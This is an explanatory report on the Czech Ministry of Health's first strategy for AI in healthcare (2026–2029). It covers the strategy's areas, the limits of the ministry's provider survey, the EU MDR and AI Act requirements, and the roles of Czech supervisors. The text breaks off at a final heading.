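# The Czech health ministry's first strategy for AI in healthcare, 2026–2029

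## What the strategy is and the health system it applies to

The *Resortní strategie pro umělou inteligenci ve zdravotnictví 2026–2029* (Departmental Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare) is the Czech Ministry of Health's first plan for using AI in hospitals and doctors' practices. The ministry, under Minister Adam Vojtěch, presented it on 24 November 2026. It covers how providers should test and choose AI tools and protect patients' data, what staff need to learn, and which tools public health insurance should pay for. The ministry also opened a website on AI in healthcare for patients and health workers.

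Before the strategy, 67.6 percent of the 105 Czech providers that answered a ministry survey were already using or testing AI in clinical practice, according to Ministerstvo zdravotnictví's *Národní průzkum využívání umělé inteligence ve zdravotnictví* (2026). The ministry objects that they do so separately. One hospital can test a new tool successfully while another has no common procedure for judging its benefit and introducing it safely, as Domácí Politika's *Nemocnice dostanou jednotná pravidla pro AI i pro její úhrady* (2026) reported from the ministry's press release. Vojtěch wants proven tools to reach patients wherever they would improve care, not only at selected sites.

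Part of the reason is how tools are approved. *Odpověď Ministerstva zdravotnictví na žádost o informaci dle zákona č. 106/1999 Sb* (2026), the health ministry's reply to a freedom-of-information request, states that the country has no single central approval regime for AI in healthcare. In practice a tool goes through separate checks on how hard it is to install, its cybersecurity, its compliance with data protection law, and any other legal obstacles. If a teaching hospital puts a program for reading lung scans through these checks and finds that it helps, a smaller hospital that wants the same program still has to start from the beginning, probably with fewer IT staff and with no agreed way of relying on the first hospital's results.

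### The eight areas

The ministry divided the strategy into eight areas. Petr Kajzar, a general practitioner and medical data consultant, discusses several of these areas in more detail than the news reports do in his commentary for Root.cz, *Od hlasových asistentů k datovým standardům*.

1. Technology concerns the tools themselves, among them software that listens to a consultation and drafts the medical record.
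2. Education and digital literacy concerns what health workers must know to judge an AI output critically. The ministry found that the country had no national framework of the skills involved.
3. Ethics and regulation includes human oversight, the rule that a person can check and overrule an AI output and makes the final decision.
4. The entry of innovations concerns the path from a finished product to everyday care. Kajzar describes plans for regulatory sandboxes, settings in which developers can try out software on real data under the supervision of the authorities.
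5. Reimbursement means payment from public health insurance, for which the ministry proposes a faster route.
6. Professional guidelines are recommendations to clinicians on how to treat a given condition, here with the help of AI. In June 2025 Gřunděl (2025), then the ministry's AI consultant, listed their absence among the obstacles to AI, along with funding, conservative habits and fear of the new.
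7. Science and research has so far had no money of its own from the ministry. In April 2026 it ran no grant programme solely for AI in healthcare, and researchers and companies applied to the general research agencies.
8. Data infrastructure means the registers, standards and networks that bring health data to a tool in usable form. EU law sets part of the timetable: NZIP, the national health information portal, gives March 2029 as the date when part of the regulation on the European Health Data Space takes full effect, which falls in the strategy's last year.

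The ministry can do more in some of the eight than in others. It can write guidance with its own staff and invited experts, but paying for a tool from public insurance also involves the insurers, and the rules on data come largely from the EU.

### Rules now, or rules later

News reports differ on how much of this already exists. Domácí Politika wrote that the strategy introduces a uniform procedure for verifying AI technologies and assessing their reimbursement. In a post carried on 29 November by Zdrávko ČR (2026), an account that mirrors the ministry's posts, Vojtěch similarly said that the strategy "sets clear rules" for introducing proven technologies safely and protecting patients' data. But Brejlová reported in *Stát dohání pravidla na používání AI ve zdravotnictví* that the concrete measures are not yet finished and that the ministry will work them out in yearly action plans that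 are to turn the aims into tasks.

Brejlová's reading is correct. Further down, the Domácí Politika article itself says that the action plans will set the specific tasks, and that the strategy envisages the guidance and the clearer reimbursement procedure. Kajzar likewise writes that the ministry proposes a fast route to reimbursement and plans to issue guidance on clinicians' legal duties.

Under the strategy's principles, providers are to choose technologies by clinical benefit, safety, cost and the protection of patients' data, and the final decision about care is to stay under human oversight. A hospital that adopted these criteria would still have to decide how large a benefit is enough, how many patients to measure it on, and whether a result from another hospital counts.

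### Legal weight and approval

A departmental (*resortní*) strategy sets out what one ministry intends to do. It is not a law, which only parliament can pass, or a decree (*vyhláška*), which a ministry can issue only where a law empowers it to. The Czech Charter of Fundamental Rights and Freedoms allows the state to impose duties only on the basis of law, so a private clinic breaks no rule merely by ignoring the strategy, and an insurer does not have to pay for an AI tool just because the strategy favours such tools. The binding rules on medical devices, personal data and AI come from elsewhere and apply regardless of the strategy.

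Much of what the ministry plans to issue under the strategy will also be non-binding. It publishes its methodological guidelines in its official bulletin, the *Věstník*, and Gřunděl's slides describe the one on AI in clinical practice as "not a regulation" but a guide. Such guidelines can still help a hospital director defend a purchase or a doctor defend a decision. Any parts of the strategy that the ministry later writes into a decree will be binding.

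It is unclear who approved the strategy and when. Domácí Politika and Brejlová both report that the ministry presented it and mention a deadline that runs from its approval, but neither dates the approval or names the body responsible. Kajzar calls the document "freshly approved" and places the approval at the end of 2026, but does not name the body either. Other Czech strategies are clearer about this. The general plan for health policy, Ministerstvo zdravotnictví's *Strategický rámec rozvoje péče o zdraví v České republice do roku 2035* (2025), opens with a table that lists the government as the approving body, the date (12 November 2025) and the resolution number (862/25). The government also approved the national AI strategy, which covers all sectors, in 2024.

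None of the accounts of the health AI strategy mentions a government resolution, so the ministry probably approved the strategy internally, which would be enough for a document of this kind. The first action plans are due within six months of approval. If approval came on the day the ministry presented the strategy, the plans are due by 24 May 2027.

### Insurers, hospitals and state bodies

Czech healthcare is funded through compulsory public insurance, which covers permanent residents and anyone who works for an employer based in the country. Employers and employees together pay 13.5 percent of gross wages, the self-employed pay their own contributions, and the state pays for children, pensioners, registered jobseekers and some other groups. The money goes to public health insurance funds, and people can choose which one to join. The largest, VZP, insures more than half the population.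 The funds do not compete on price because the law fixes the contributions. A redistribution scheme moves money towards funds whose members are older or more expensive to treat.

The funds sign contracts with providers and pay them for care. A fund may pay for a procedure that uses an AI tool, or the hospital may buy the tool out of its general budget, as it would a new monitor or scanner.

The health ministry's authority over a hospital depends on who owns it. The ministry runs the large teaching hospitals. Regions own many of the general hospitals, often through joint-stock companies, and towns and private chains own others. Most general practitioners and outpatient specialists work in private practices. The ministry can instruct the director of a hospital it runs to follow a common procedure for AI, but it can influence regional hospitals and private practices only through persuasion,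 funding or legislation. The strategy most needs to reach hospitals without a large research department, and most of these are outside the ministry's direct control.

The ministry runs hospitals, drafts health legislation and issues decrees, including a yearly decree on payments to providers. At the start of 2026 it set up a section for health technologies, which has a department for innovation and digital technologies. The ministry does not approve individual AI tools.

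SÚKL, the State Institute for Drug Control, supervises medical devices, which are products, including software, that their makers intend for diagnosis, treatment or another medical purpose. According to the health ministry's reply, SÚKL becomes involved when a provider uses AI software as a medical device or when someone tests it in a clinical trial. In a trial, SÚKL assesses safety and an ethics committee assesses the ethical aspects. SÚKL does not supervise software that only plans staff rotas.

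Two further bodies deal with data. NCEZ, the National Centre for Electronic Healthcare, publishes answers to common questions about AI. It is also part of the ministry's effort to build shared digital services for the whole system, including basic registers, a network for exchanging records, a tool for managing patients' consent and a national portal. Ministerstvo zdravotnictví (2025) gave 1 January 2026 as the target date for launching the components required by law. ÚZIS, the Institute of Health Information and Statistics, runs the National Health Information System, a set of national registers and statistics. Slides on NZIP list further development of its register platform among the projects that draw on the country's EU-backed recovery plan. Kajzar considers the information system a huge advantage for the Czech Republic in data infrastructure.

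### The tools in question

The strategy covers very different kinds of software, and most of what Czech hospitals use has little in common with a chatbot. They use AI most often in medical imaging, where it does two separate jobs.

One is to help produce the image. Software trained on large numbers of scans can produce a clear image from less raw data, so the patient spends less time in a magnetic resonance scanner or receives a smaller dose of radiation from a CT scan. The ministry's survey slides show examination times falling from 4:02 to 2:19 in one example and from 4:35 to 1:35 in another, presumably in minutes and seconds. These are illustrations, and the slides don't give the number of patients. Vojtěch gave the same benefits as examples in a post that Zdrávko ČR (2026) carried three days after the presentation, with a video of specialists from two Prague teaching hospitals.

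The other use is reading the finished image. SÚKL's patient guide, *Umělá inteligence ve zdravotnictví* (2026), gives Czech examples. Carebot marks small nodules and shadows on X-rays, lung CT scans and mammograms. ColoMaia points out polyps during a colonoscopy, and Aireen checks eye photographs of people with diabetes for retinal damage. POSITIV Business & Style (2026) reported that screening for this damage was the only AI-based service that Czech health insurance paid for.

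Decision support is a broader category of software that goes through a patient's data and alerts the clinician to something that may need action. Kardi AI searches long heart recordings for occasional rhythm disturbances that a short examination at a doctor's office could miss. Datlowe scans hospital records in real time for threatening infections and prescription problems. SÚKL describes certified software of this kind as a tireless second pair of eyes, but warns that it usually does worse on unusual cases because its training data contains few of them.

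Note-taking tools, such as the Czech Auris One, are meant to reduce paperwork. They draft the report from the conversation between doctor and patient, and the doctor then corrects it. Kajzar estimates, from foreign surveys and his own experience, that doctors spend one to two hours on documentation for every hour of direct care. But he warns that if a tool puts one long paragraph into practice software that is twenty or thirty years old, the doctor saves time but no other program can use the result. Other programs need the patient's history, medication and working diagnosis in separate, standardised fields. A few suppliers dominate the Czech market for practice software, and he thinks they have little interest in opening their systems to outside tools.

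SÚKL considers general chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini, suitable for explaining medical terms, summarising long reports, translating, or preparing questions for a doctor. It advises patients against using them to reach a diagnosis, or to start or stop a treatment. They are not medical devices and have not gone through certification, the check under EU law that allows a device onto the market. SÚKL says the same of ChatGPT Health, which is presented as a health assistant. Whether software counts as a medical device depends on the purpose its maker declares, so a program that evaluates a chest X-ray and alerts the doctor to a suspicious finding is one, but a chatbot that explains the word "pneumonia" is not.

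Hospitals can choose their imaging software but not what patients consult at home. According to POSITIV Business & Style, patients often arrive with a chatbot's answer printed out.

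## How many Czech providers use AI, and what the survey can show

The ministry published its survey in February 2026, nine months before it presented the strategy. The questionnaire had 30 questions, and 105 respondents completed it. The ministry describes this as its largest survey so far on AI in healthcare.

The ministry's slides give five main percentages from the survey, and Brejlová reported two more, on providers' internal rules for AI. The table shows each percentage with the nearest whole number of respondents, assuming all 105 answered every question.

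| Finding | Share | Respondents, if out of 105 |
|---|---|---|
| Use or test AI in clinical practice | 67.6% | 71 |
| Use or test AI in radiology | 82.9% | 87 |
| See a significant benefit from AI in clinical practice | 45.7% | 48 |
| Would welcome a common strategy | 84.7% | 89 |
| Would like to join pilot projects | 41.9% | 44 |
| Have no internal rules for using AI | 39% | 41 |
| Have only informal rules | almost 30% | about 31 |

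The radiology row lists 87 providers using or testing AI, which cannot be right if only 71 do so anywhere in clinical practice.

The 82.9 percent most likely refers only to providers that already use or test AI. There should be 71 of these, but no whole number out of 71 gives 82.9 percent (58 gives 81.7 and 59 gives 83.1). However, 58 out of 70 does, so perhaps one provider skipped the question. In that case, about 55 percent of the 105 use or test AI in radiology. The base could also be providers with a radiology department, since most general practitioners have no scanner. Or all 105 may have answered, and 16 of them have radiology software that they did not think of as AI in clinical practice, such as the image reconstruction inside a new scanner. It is not clear from the ministry's slides which explanation is right. On any of them, most providers with AI have it in radiology, but it is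 not safe to conclude that four in five Czech providers use AI in radiology.

### Who answered

One slide has the heading "Number of respondents approached", but the only number under it is the 105 completed questionnaires. The slides don't give the number of providers that the ministry contacted or explain how it chose them. The response rate is therefore unknown, and the 105 could be most of the providers contacted or a small share of them.

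The ministry also charted the respondents by type of provider and by region. The mix of provider types matters a great deal because a teaching hospital and a village practice each count as one provider. Suppose, for illustration, that 90 percent of hospitals and 30 percent of practices use or test AI. A sample of 66 hospitals and 39 practices would give almost exactly the ministry's 67.6 percent. With 39 hospitals and 66 practices, the same rates would give 52 percent.

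The ministry has documented other surveys better. Its *Průzkum postojů zdravotnických profesionálů a veřejnosti k telemedicíně* (2025), on attitudes to telemedicine, gives the fieldwork dates, the methods of collecting answers, and the characteristics on which the sample of 500 health professionals was meant to be representative (profession, region, type of facility and age).

If the 105 were a simple random sample of Czech providers, the standard error would be √(0.676 × 0.324 / 105), or about 0.046. Multiplying by 1.96 would give a margin of about 9 percentage points and a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 59 to 77 percent.

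That interval accounts only for chance in drawing the sample, not for self-selection, which is probably the larger problem. A provider that has bought an AI tool has more reason to answer 30 questions about AI than one that has not. If providers with AI were twice as likely to reply, a true share of 51 percent would produce the survey's result, and if they were three times as likely, 41 percent would. Both figures are well below the interval. The error could also run the other way, for instance if busy teaching hospitals ignored the questionnaire, but that seems less likely. Collecting more questionnaires in the same way would narrow the interval without reducing this error.

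### Using and testing

The 67.6 percent includes both providers that rely on AI every day and providers that are only testing it. The ministry's wording, "uses or tests", is in the present tense, but Brejlová wrote that two thirds of institutions use AI or have at least tested it, which would also include a hospital that tried a tool and stopped using it.

The slides do not separate the two groups, and the difference may be large. In mammography, about 30 percent of Czech sites use AI and many others are testing it, according to Jan Daneš, who chairs the ministry's breast screening commission. Týden.cz's *Smlouvy zdržují AI ve zdravotnictví. Její přínos pro mamografii je přitom klíčový* (2026) reported his estimate, which is informed but comes from a promotional event where Carebot was launching its mammography software. If another 30 percent of sites were testing AI, a combined figure would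 be double the share that use it.

Moving from testing AI to using it also takes time. At the same event, Gřunděl, who now heads the ministry's innovation department, said that a hospital and a manufacturer can take up to nine months to agree on a contract, mainly because of data protection and cybersecurity.

A Dutch survey counted AI applications separately by stage. Skipr, a Dutch healthcare news site, reported that the average hospital had three in development, four in pilots and five in production. Hospitals considered only two of the five in production valuable in practice.

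The Czech survey would count such a hospital as one "yes". It would count the AGEL hospital in Nový Jičín the same way, although *AI a moderní technologie (nejen) v neurologii* (Volný, 2025) lists twelve uses of AI there, from chest X-rays and prostate scans to hospital infections and a virtual nurse. A practice trying out a single heart monitor would also be one "yes". The percentage measures how many providers have some contact with AI, not how much of their work involves it.

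### Benefits, rules and training

In the survey, 71 respondents use or test AI and 48 see a significant benefit from it, so at most 68 percent of the users and testers see one. The rest may still find the tools somewhat useful. The ministry asked respondents to rate their agreement with a series of statements from 1 to 5, and the slides don't explain which ratings count as seeing a significant benefit. Some providers may also have only just begun testing.

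The answers on benefit are also personal opinions. The question about training addresses one person ("which would you prefer"), so a single employee probably filled in the form for a whole hospital. A radiologist and a finance director at the same hospital might have answered differently.

The 84.7 percent in favour of a common strategy is a weak result for similar reasons. Respondents could welcome a strategy without committing to anything, and the figure doesn't show what they wanted in it. The interest in pilots is more useful. Self-selection matters little there, because the ministry needs willing providers rather than a representative sample, and 44 volunteers are plenty to begin with.

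Some providers may have no internal rules on AI because they don't use it. Of the 105 respondents, 34 neither use nor test AI in clinical practice, and 41 have no rules at all. If all 34 are among those 41, only 7 of the providers that use or test clinical AI have no rules.

At most 33 of the providers that answered have formal rules, since 41 have no rules and 31 have informal ones. Even if all 33 are among the 71 that use or test clinical AI, the other 38, more than half, do so without formal rules. This is the survey's best evidence that the strategy addresses a real need, though the finding covers only the providers that answered, regardless of how the ministry chose them.

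Some of the institutions without AI rules may have had little time to write them. The ministry published its guidance to providers on AI in clinical practice in *Věstník MZD ČR* (2025) on 19 November 2025, three months before the survey results. Brejlová wrote in November 2026 that 39 percent of institutions have no rules "at this moment", but the figure was nine months old by then.

On training, the ministry offered seven options:

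| Preferred training | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Practical workshops with particular tools | 27.8% |
| Short online modules on the basics | 17.7% |
| Legal and ethical aspects | 15.5% |
| Courses for "AI ambassadors" in the workplace | 14.8% |
| Data, interoperability and cybersecurity | 14.1% |
| Longer courses with a certificate | 7.2% |
| No interest in training on AI | 2.9% |

These percentages are shares of all answers, not of respondents. They add up to 100, but respondents could evidently choose more than one option, because no whole number out of 105 gives 27.8 percent. The smallest total that fits all seven percentages is 277 answers, or between two and three per respondent. If that is the total, 77 of the 105 respondents (73 percent) wanted practical workshops and 8 (almost 8 percent) wanted no training. Reading the percentages as shares of respondents would greatly understate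 both groups.

### Two earlier surveys

Brejlová cited the ministry's result alongside an older finding that 64 percent of Czech hospitals use AI, from a survey for a conference of the Czech Association for Artificial Intelligence in late 2024. CzechTrade's *Two-Thirds of Czech Hospitals Utilise Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reported that 70 percent of hospitals took part and that "use" meant some form of AI in diagnostics or data processing. About 45 percent of hospital representatives said AI supported their clinical practice, 15 percent found it misleading or of no benefit, and the rest could not yet tell.

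If the 64 percent is a share of the hospitals that took part, it equals 45 percent of all Czech hospitals. Another 30 percent did not take part, so the true share could be anywhere from 45 to 75 percent.

NCEZ, the ministry's centre for electronic healthcare, ran a smaller survey the following year. It approached 41 hospitals, and 33 answered its 14 questions. All 33 said they actively used AI, according to NCEZ's press release of 8 July, *Umělá inteligence je už běžnou součástí českých nemocnic* (2025). Even if none of the eight hospitals that didn't respond used AI, the share among those approached would be 80 percent. But NCEZ does not explain in the press release how it picked the 41 hospitals, a minority of those in the country.

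NCEZ gave radiology 22.9 percent and administration 15.3 percent. The radiology figure must be a share of all the fields that the hospitals named, because 22.9 percent of 33 hospitals is not a whole number. It could come from 30 mentions of radiology among 131 answers, for example, in which case nearly every hospital would already have been using AI in radiology. Comparing it directly with the 82.9 percent of 2026 would therefore be misleading, because it would suggest an enormous increase.

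| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CzechTrade, late 2024 | 70% of Czech hospitals | Some form of AI in diagnostics or data processing | 64% |
| NCEZ, July 2025 | 33 of 41 hospitals approached | Active use, administration included | 100% |
| Ministerstvo zdravotnictví, February 2026 | 105 providers, number approached not stated | Use or testing in clinical practice | 67.6% |

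These results do not show a trend, because the surveys asked different providers about different things. Read as a trend, they would mean that every hospital adopted AI within eight months and a third gave it up by the following February. A hospital that used AI only for paperwork counted as a user in NCEZ's 2025 survey but would not count toward the ministry's 67.6 percent. The ministry's figure would include a hospital that was only testing AI to read scans, even though that hospital might not have described itself to NCEZ as an active user. The ministry also surveyed providers other than hospitals.

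Leaving out the NCEZ result does not help much. The increase from 64 to 67.6 percent is smaller than the ministry survey's margin of error, even on the generous assumption of a random sample, so it is not reliable evidence of slow growth. The shares that see a benefit, about 45 and 45.7 percent, come from two different questions, so their similarity is a coincidence and does not show stability.

To measure a trend, the ministry would have to ask comparable providers the same question each time. In July 2025 Gřunděl said the next round should include more hospitals. A larger group would improve coverage, but the ministry could compare the results with the earlier ones only if it also reported the original 33 hospitals separately.

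### Evidence from contracts and daily use

Some evidence of AI use does not depend on who answers a survey. Volný, a neurologist who chairs ČSAIM, the Czech medical society for AI, reported in December 2025 that 23 stroke centres use one AI system to help assess brain scans. The system had processed 31,783 acute cases since August 2023, or more than 1,100 a month. Volný disclosed that he works with two makers of medical AI, Brainomix and Carebot, but counts of processed cases are less ambiguous than a survey answer of "uses or tests".

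Hospitals can also list the AI they use. The General University Hospital in Prague (Všeobecná fakultní nemocnice v Praze) did this for its imaging departments in *Poskytnutí informací podle zákona č. 106/1999 Sb., o svobodném přístupu k informacím* (2026), its answer to a freedom-of-information request.

The ministry could build a wider count from public records. In its reply to such a request, it said that hospitals' contracts for AI software are in the public register of contracts, where anyone can search for them by hospital. A count of these contracts would miss most private practices and AI built into new scanners. But it would show which public hospitals have bought a tool, and the ministry could repeat it in the same way for its evaluations of the strategy, which Domácí Politika reported are planned for 2028 and 2030.

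## What the law already requires before an AI tool may be used

Two EU regulations govern whether a maker may sell an AI tool to a Czech hospital and what the hospital must do once it has one. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) has applied since May 2021. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, takes effect in stages until August 2028. Both bind makers and hospitals directly, so the ministry cannot waive a requirement for a promising tool or keep a properly certified device off the Czech market.

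### Intended purpose and risk classes

Software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, which can be predicting or monitoring disease as well as diagnosing or treating it. Evidence of that intention includes the label, the instructions, the clinical evaluation and the advertising. A disclaimer in the instructions therefore does little to keep a product from counting as a medical device if the maker's website promises earlier detection of cancer. Classification depends on the intended purpose and not the technology, so the same image-recognition network can be a medical device in a product for finding tumours but not in one for sorting holiday photographs.

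The MDR has four risk classes, and its Rule 11 assigns software to them:

| Class | Software in this class | Who checks it before sale |
|---|---|---|
| I | Medical software that fits none of the classes below | The maker alone |
| IIa | Informs decisions on diagnosis or treatment, or monitors bodily processes | A notified body |
| IIb | Informs decisions that could cause serious harm or an operation, or monitors vital signs where a change could mean immediate danger | A notified body |
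| III | Informs decisions that could cause death or irreversible harm | A notified body |

A notified body is an independent organisation that a national authority has judged competent to assess devices. The maker chooses and pays the body, which can be in any EU country. The body audits the maker's quality management and examines the technical documentation, including the clinical evidence that the software does what the maker claims. If the body issues a certificate, the maker can put the CE mark on the product, with the body's four-digit number beside it. The maker must then keep collecting data on the device and report serious incidents.

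The CE mark is valid throughout the EU, so a tool that a German body has certified needs no second approval from SÚKL, which does not certify devices.

ČSAIM's chair told POSITIV that certification takes about 12 to 18 months. This is one expert's estimate, and it probably leaves out the time a maker spends gathering evidence before applying. The aim is to cut certification to six months or less, but the chair said the certifying bodies need enough staff who understand AI.

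The ministry has little influence over how fast notified bodies work. The European Commission has more, and in May 2026 it adopted Implementing Regulation 2026/977 on certification, which the industry association MedTech Europe welcomed in its *MedTech Monthly May 2026* (2026). The regulation includes rules on the bodies' price quotations and timelines. These rules do not cover contracts signed before 25 February 2027, and the notified bodies have raised doubts about whether they have the resources to comply, according to Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026).

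### When a medical tool is high-risk

The European Commission's online overview *AI Act* describes the Act's four levels of risk as unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or none. The high-risk level matters most for medical tools. A tool is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and a notified body must assess the device. It is also high-risk if its purpose appears in the Act's Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes sorting emergency patients by urgency.

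The MDR class therefore largely determines whether software is high-risk. Software that helps with diagnosis is normally in class IIa or above, so it needs assessment by a notified body and is high-risk. Class I software is not high-risk unless it has a purpose listed in Annex III or serves as a safety component in a higher-class device.

AI that is only one part of a larger device, such as the software that turns raw scanner data into an image, is harder to classify. In 2026 the EU narrowed the meaning of "safety component" to exclude AI used solely for convenience, efficiency or better performance where safety is not at stake. A component still counts if its failure would endanger health. A maker could argue that faster image reconstruction only improves performance, but reconstruction software that blurred out a small tumour could endanger a patient's health.

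### What the maker and the hospital must do

The AI Act calls the maker of an AI tool the "provider" and the hospital that uses it the "deployer", which is confusing because "provider" in healthcare usually means the hospital.

The maker of a high-risk tool must manage its risks throughout its life, and must train and test it on data that represent its intended patients. The tool must log its operation, allow human oversight, and withstand errors and cyberattacks. Its instructions must include its accuracy and known limitations.

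The hospital must follow those instructions and assign competent people to oversee the tool. It must check that the data it feeds in are suitable, monitor how the tool performs, and keep the logs for at least six months. If the tool appears dangerous, the hospital must stop using it and inform the maker. It must also tell staff before introducing a high-risk tool at work. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act with the changes marked, lists these duties in full.

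The MDR places nearly all of its duties on manufacturers, so the hospital's duties under the AI Act are largely new. The ministry wants hospitals to follow a common procedure when they introduce AI, and this list would be a sensible start.

### The dates after the omnibus

The duties for high-risk tools do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "digital omnibus" on AI, postponed them because the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. It came into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the start date for medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028.

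| Date | What applies or falls due |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices; duty to support staff's AI literacy, which the omnibus later softened |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules, such as telling people that they are talking to an AI |
| 2 August 2027 | Each member state has a working AI sandbox; the Commission has specified which duties overlap with product law |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III |
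| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities |

Emergency triage software can be a medical device and also fall under Annex III. The omnibus requires such software to go through the assessment for devices but doesn't specify which of the two starting dates applies. A cautious maker would prepare for the earlier one, December 2027.

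The law presumes that a maker who follows the standards complies with the corresponding requirements. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, when the rest were still in development. Without a standard, a maker has to work out for itself what counts as representative data or sufficient accuracy, and the notified body may disagree.

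The one-year postponement can exempt some systems for longer than a year. Under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market before the rules start to apply to it has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If one unit of a model was sold before that date, the exemption covers the whole model, so the maker can keep selling new copies of the unchanged product to new hospitals.

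If certification takes 12 to 18 months, a company that began on 24 November 2026, the day the ministry presented the strategy, would finish between November 2027 and May 2028. If it then put the tool on the market before August 2028, the tool and the hospitals using it would be exempt from the high-risk duties until the tool's design changed significantly. Most of the tools that Czech hospitals use today are exempt on the same terms. The exemption may not last long, because makers often retrain and update AI software, but it is not always obvious which updates are significant.

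Tools intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, which is after the strategy ends. It is debatable whether a state-run teaching hospital counts as a public authority.

### Czech law and Czech supervisors

The Czech government proposed postponing some of the duties by two years, until companies had enough guidance, but other member states refused, according to I-STAR. On 28 May 2025 the government approved a plan to implement the Act, and that autumn the Ministry of Industry and Trade produced a draft law.

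The draft Czech act leaves most duties to the EU's AI Act. It adds Czech procedures, institutions and penalties, as epravo.cz's *Umělá inteligence a CorpTech v kontextu právní regulace* explains. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Czech Republic* expected parliament to adopt the draft in 2026. The legislation was still missing in August, but Dohnal (2026) pointed out in *Legal News for Businesses in the Czech Republic* that the AI Act's transparency rules applied regardless. Even without a Czech act, a clinic that hides that its telephone assistant is an AI would break EU law, although a Czech authority might struggle to fine it.

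The gap matters less for diagnostic tools, because the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply to them only from 2028 and SÚKL already supervises them as medical devices. Under the Act, the authority that supervises a regulated product also supervises the AI in it by default, so SÚKL would take on this role unless Czech law names another body.

Other authorities have smaller roles. The Czech Telecommunication Office advises companies on the transparency rules. *Implementace AI Act v ČR*, by the Czech standards and metrology office (ÚNMZ), sets out that ÚNMZ is to decide which organisations are competent to certify AI systems and then oversee them. ÚNMZ will not certify anything itself. The Czech Standardization Agency is to oversee a regulatory sandbox. The EU requires a national sandbox by August 2027, which gives the strategy's plans for sandboxes a deadline, but it requires only one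 and does not reserve it for healthcare.

### The checks inside a hospital

A CE mark allows a hospital to buy a tool but does not show that the tool will run safely on the hospital's network. Separate checks cover installation, cybersecurity, data protection and legal compliance. In its spring 2026 reply to an information request, the health ministry said that it does not systematically assess AI systems, except medical devices, and that the system's operator, typically the hospital, is mainly responsible for the data protection checks.

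A certified AI tool can still fail any of several checks at the hospital that buys it. Suppose a regional hospital buys a certified program for reading mammograms. The IT department has to connect it to the image archive, which may be too old. The security team asks whether images leave the building and who can log in remotely. The data protection officer examines what the maker may do with the images, and the lawyers negotiate the contract.

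A tool that does not yet have a CE mark can reach patients through a clinical trial, which SÚKL reviews. Since July 2026, the AI Act has also included rules for testing AI medical devices in real-world conditions before they go on sale. These rules apply in addition to the existing law on trials.

In its reply, the ministry named two problems that these checks do not solve. Czech healthcare has no uniform method for assessing the risks of AI systems, so one hospital's security team may accept what another rejects. The rules for self-learning algorithms are also unsettled. A notified body certifies a particular version of a device, but these algorithms keep changing as they work. Under the AI Act, a maker can describe planned changes in advance and have them assessed with the original product, but this does not cover unforeseen changes.

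### Four tools at the boundary

An AI tool that reads chest X-rays, for example, is at least a class IIa medical device because its maker intends it to inform a diagnosis. A notified body might well insist on class IIb, since a missed tumour can do serious harm. The tool already needs a CE mark, and from August 2028 it will also be high-risk under the AI Act unless it is an older model with an unchanged design. A hospital can look up its class in ISZP, the Czech register of medical devices. The certificate covers only the stated purpose, so if the tool is certified for adults, the CE mark gives a hospital no assurance that it works on children's X-rays.

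A tool that drafts notes from a consultation is not a medical device as long as it only records and arranges what the doctor and patient said. Gřunděl's *Umělá inteligence v českém zdravotnictví* likewise placed administrative AI and diagnostic tools in separate guidelines. But a note-drafting tool can easily become a medical device. If an update adds a line suggesting that the doctor consider a pulmonary embolism, the software is informing a diagnosis and needs certification. The legal requirements also don't always match the danger. A drafted note that leaves out a penicillin allergy could kill a patient, yet no notified body will have examined the tool that wrote it.

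A general chatbot does not become a medical device when a doctor asks it for a diagnosis, because its maker did not intend it for that use. Doctors may legally ask, but nobody has certified the answers they get. In a 2025 example from Gřunděl, ChatGPT listed an unusually low heart rate as a symptom of glioblastoma, a brain tumour, although it is not a typical one. It also cited a journal article that did not exist. Newer models make fewer such mistakes but have the same legal status.

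The chatbot's maker must make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. The European Commission's AI Office, rather than a Czech authority, would usually enforce this. The Office generally supervises chatbots made by the same company as the underlying model, as with ChatGPT or Gemini.

A hospital that builds its own diagnostic assistant on top of a general model can itself legally become the maker, with all of a maker's duties, because it has given the system a medical purpose. The company behind the general model must then supply documentation and technical access, unless it has clearly stated that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one. A hospital should read the company's terms before it starts building.

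The insurer VZP's checks of doctors' bills are an example of AI in healthcare with no medical purpose. VZP tested them in dermatology and gastroenterology, on care worth about 7 billion crowns for 2.2 million patients, according to Domácí Politika's *VZP nasadí umělou inteligenci na kontrolu účtů od lékařů* (2026). It built a machine-learning model for about 500 dermatology practices that treat tumours. The model marked 20 percent of procedures as statistically unusual, and these now go to a targeted review. In gastroenterology, VZP found direct breaches of the billing rules, and more than a hundred providers had billed for more work than their contracted capacity allowed.

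VZP plans to check care worth more than 40 billion crowns in 2027, about 12 percent of what it spends on care, and to add cardiology, orthopaedics, medicines and medical devices. Its director, Ivan Duškov, expects to save billions of crowns in the first year. Even 2 billion would mean about 5 percent of the money checked was not owed. The pilot does not yet show that this is realistic, because a statistically unusual bill can be correct. A practice that specialises in melanoma, for example, will bill differently from its neighbours. Duškov said that many of the cases of exceeded capacity may be justified.

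VZP's model is not a medical device, since its purpose is financial. It is probably not high-risk under the AI Act either. Annex III covers AI that public bodies use to decide whether individuals are eligible for healthcare services, and AI for pricing their health insurance. VZP's model examines what providers bill, and Czech law sets insurance contributions. VZP plans to link data from more sources to follow a patient's whole path through the healthcare system. If it used the linked data to decide which treatment a patient was entitled to, Annex III would probably apply.

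### The complaint about double certification

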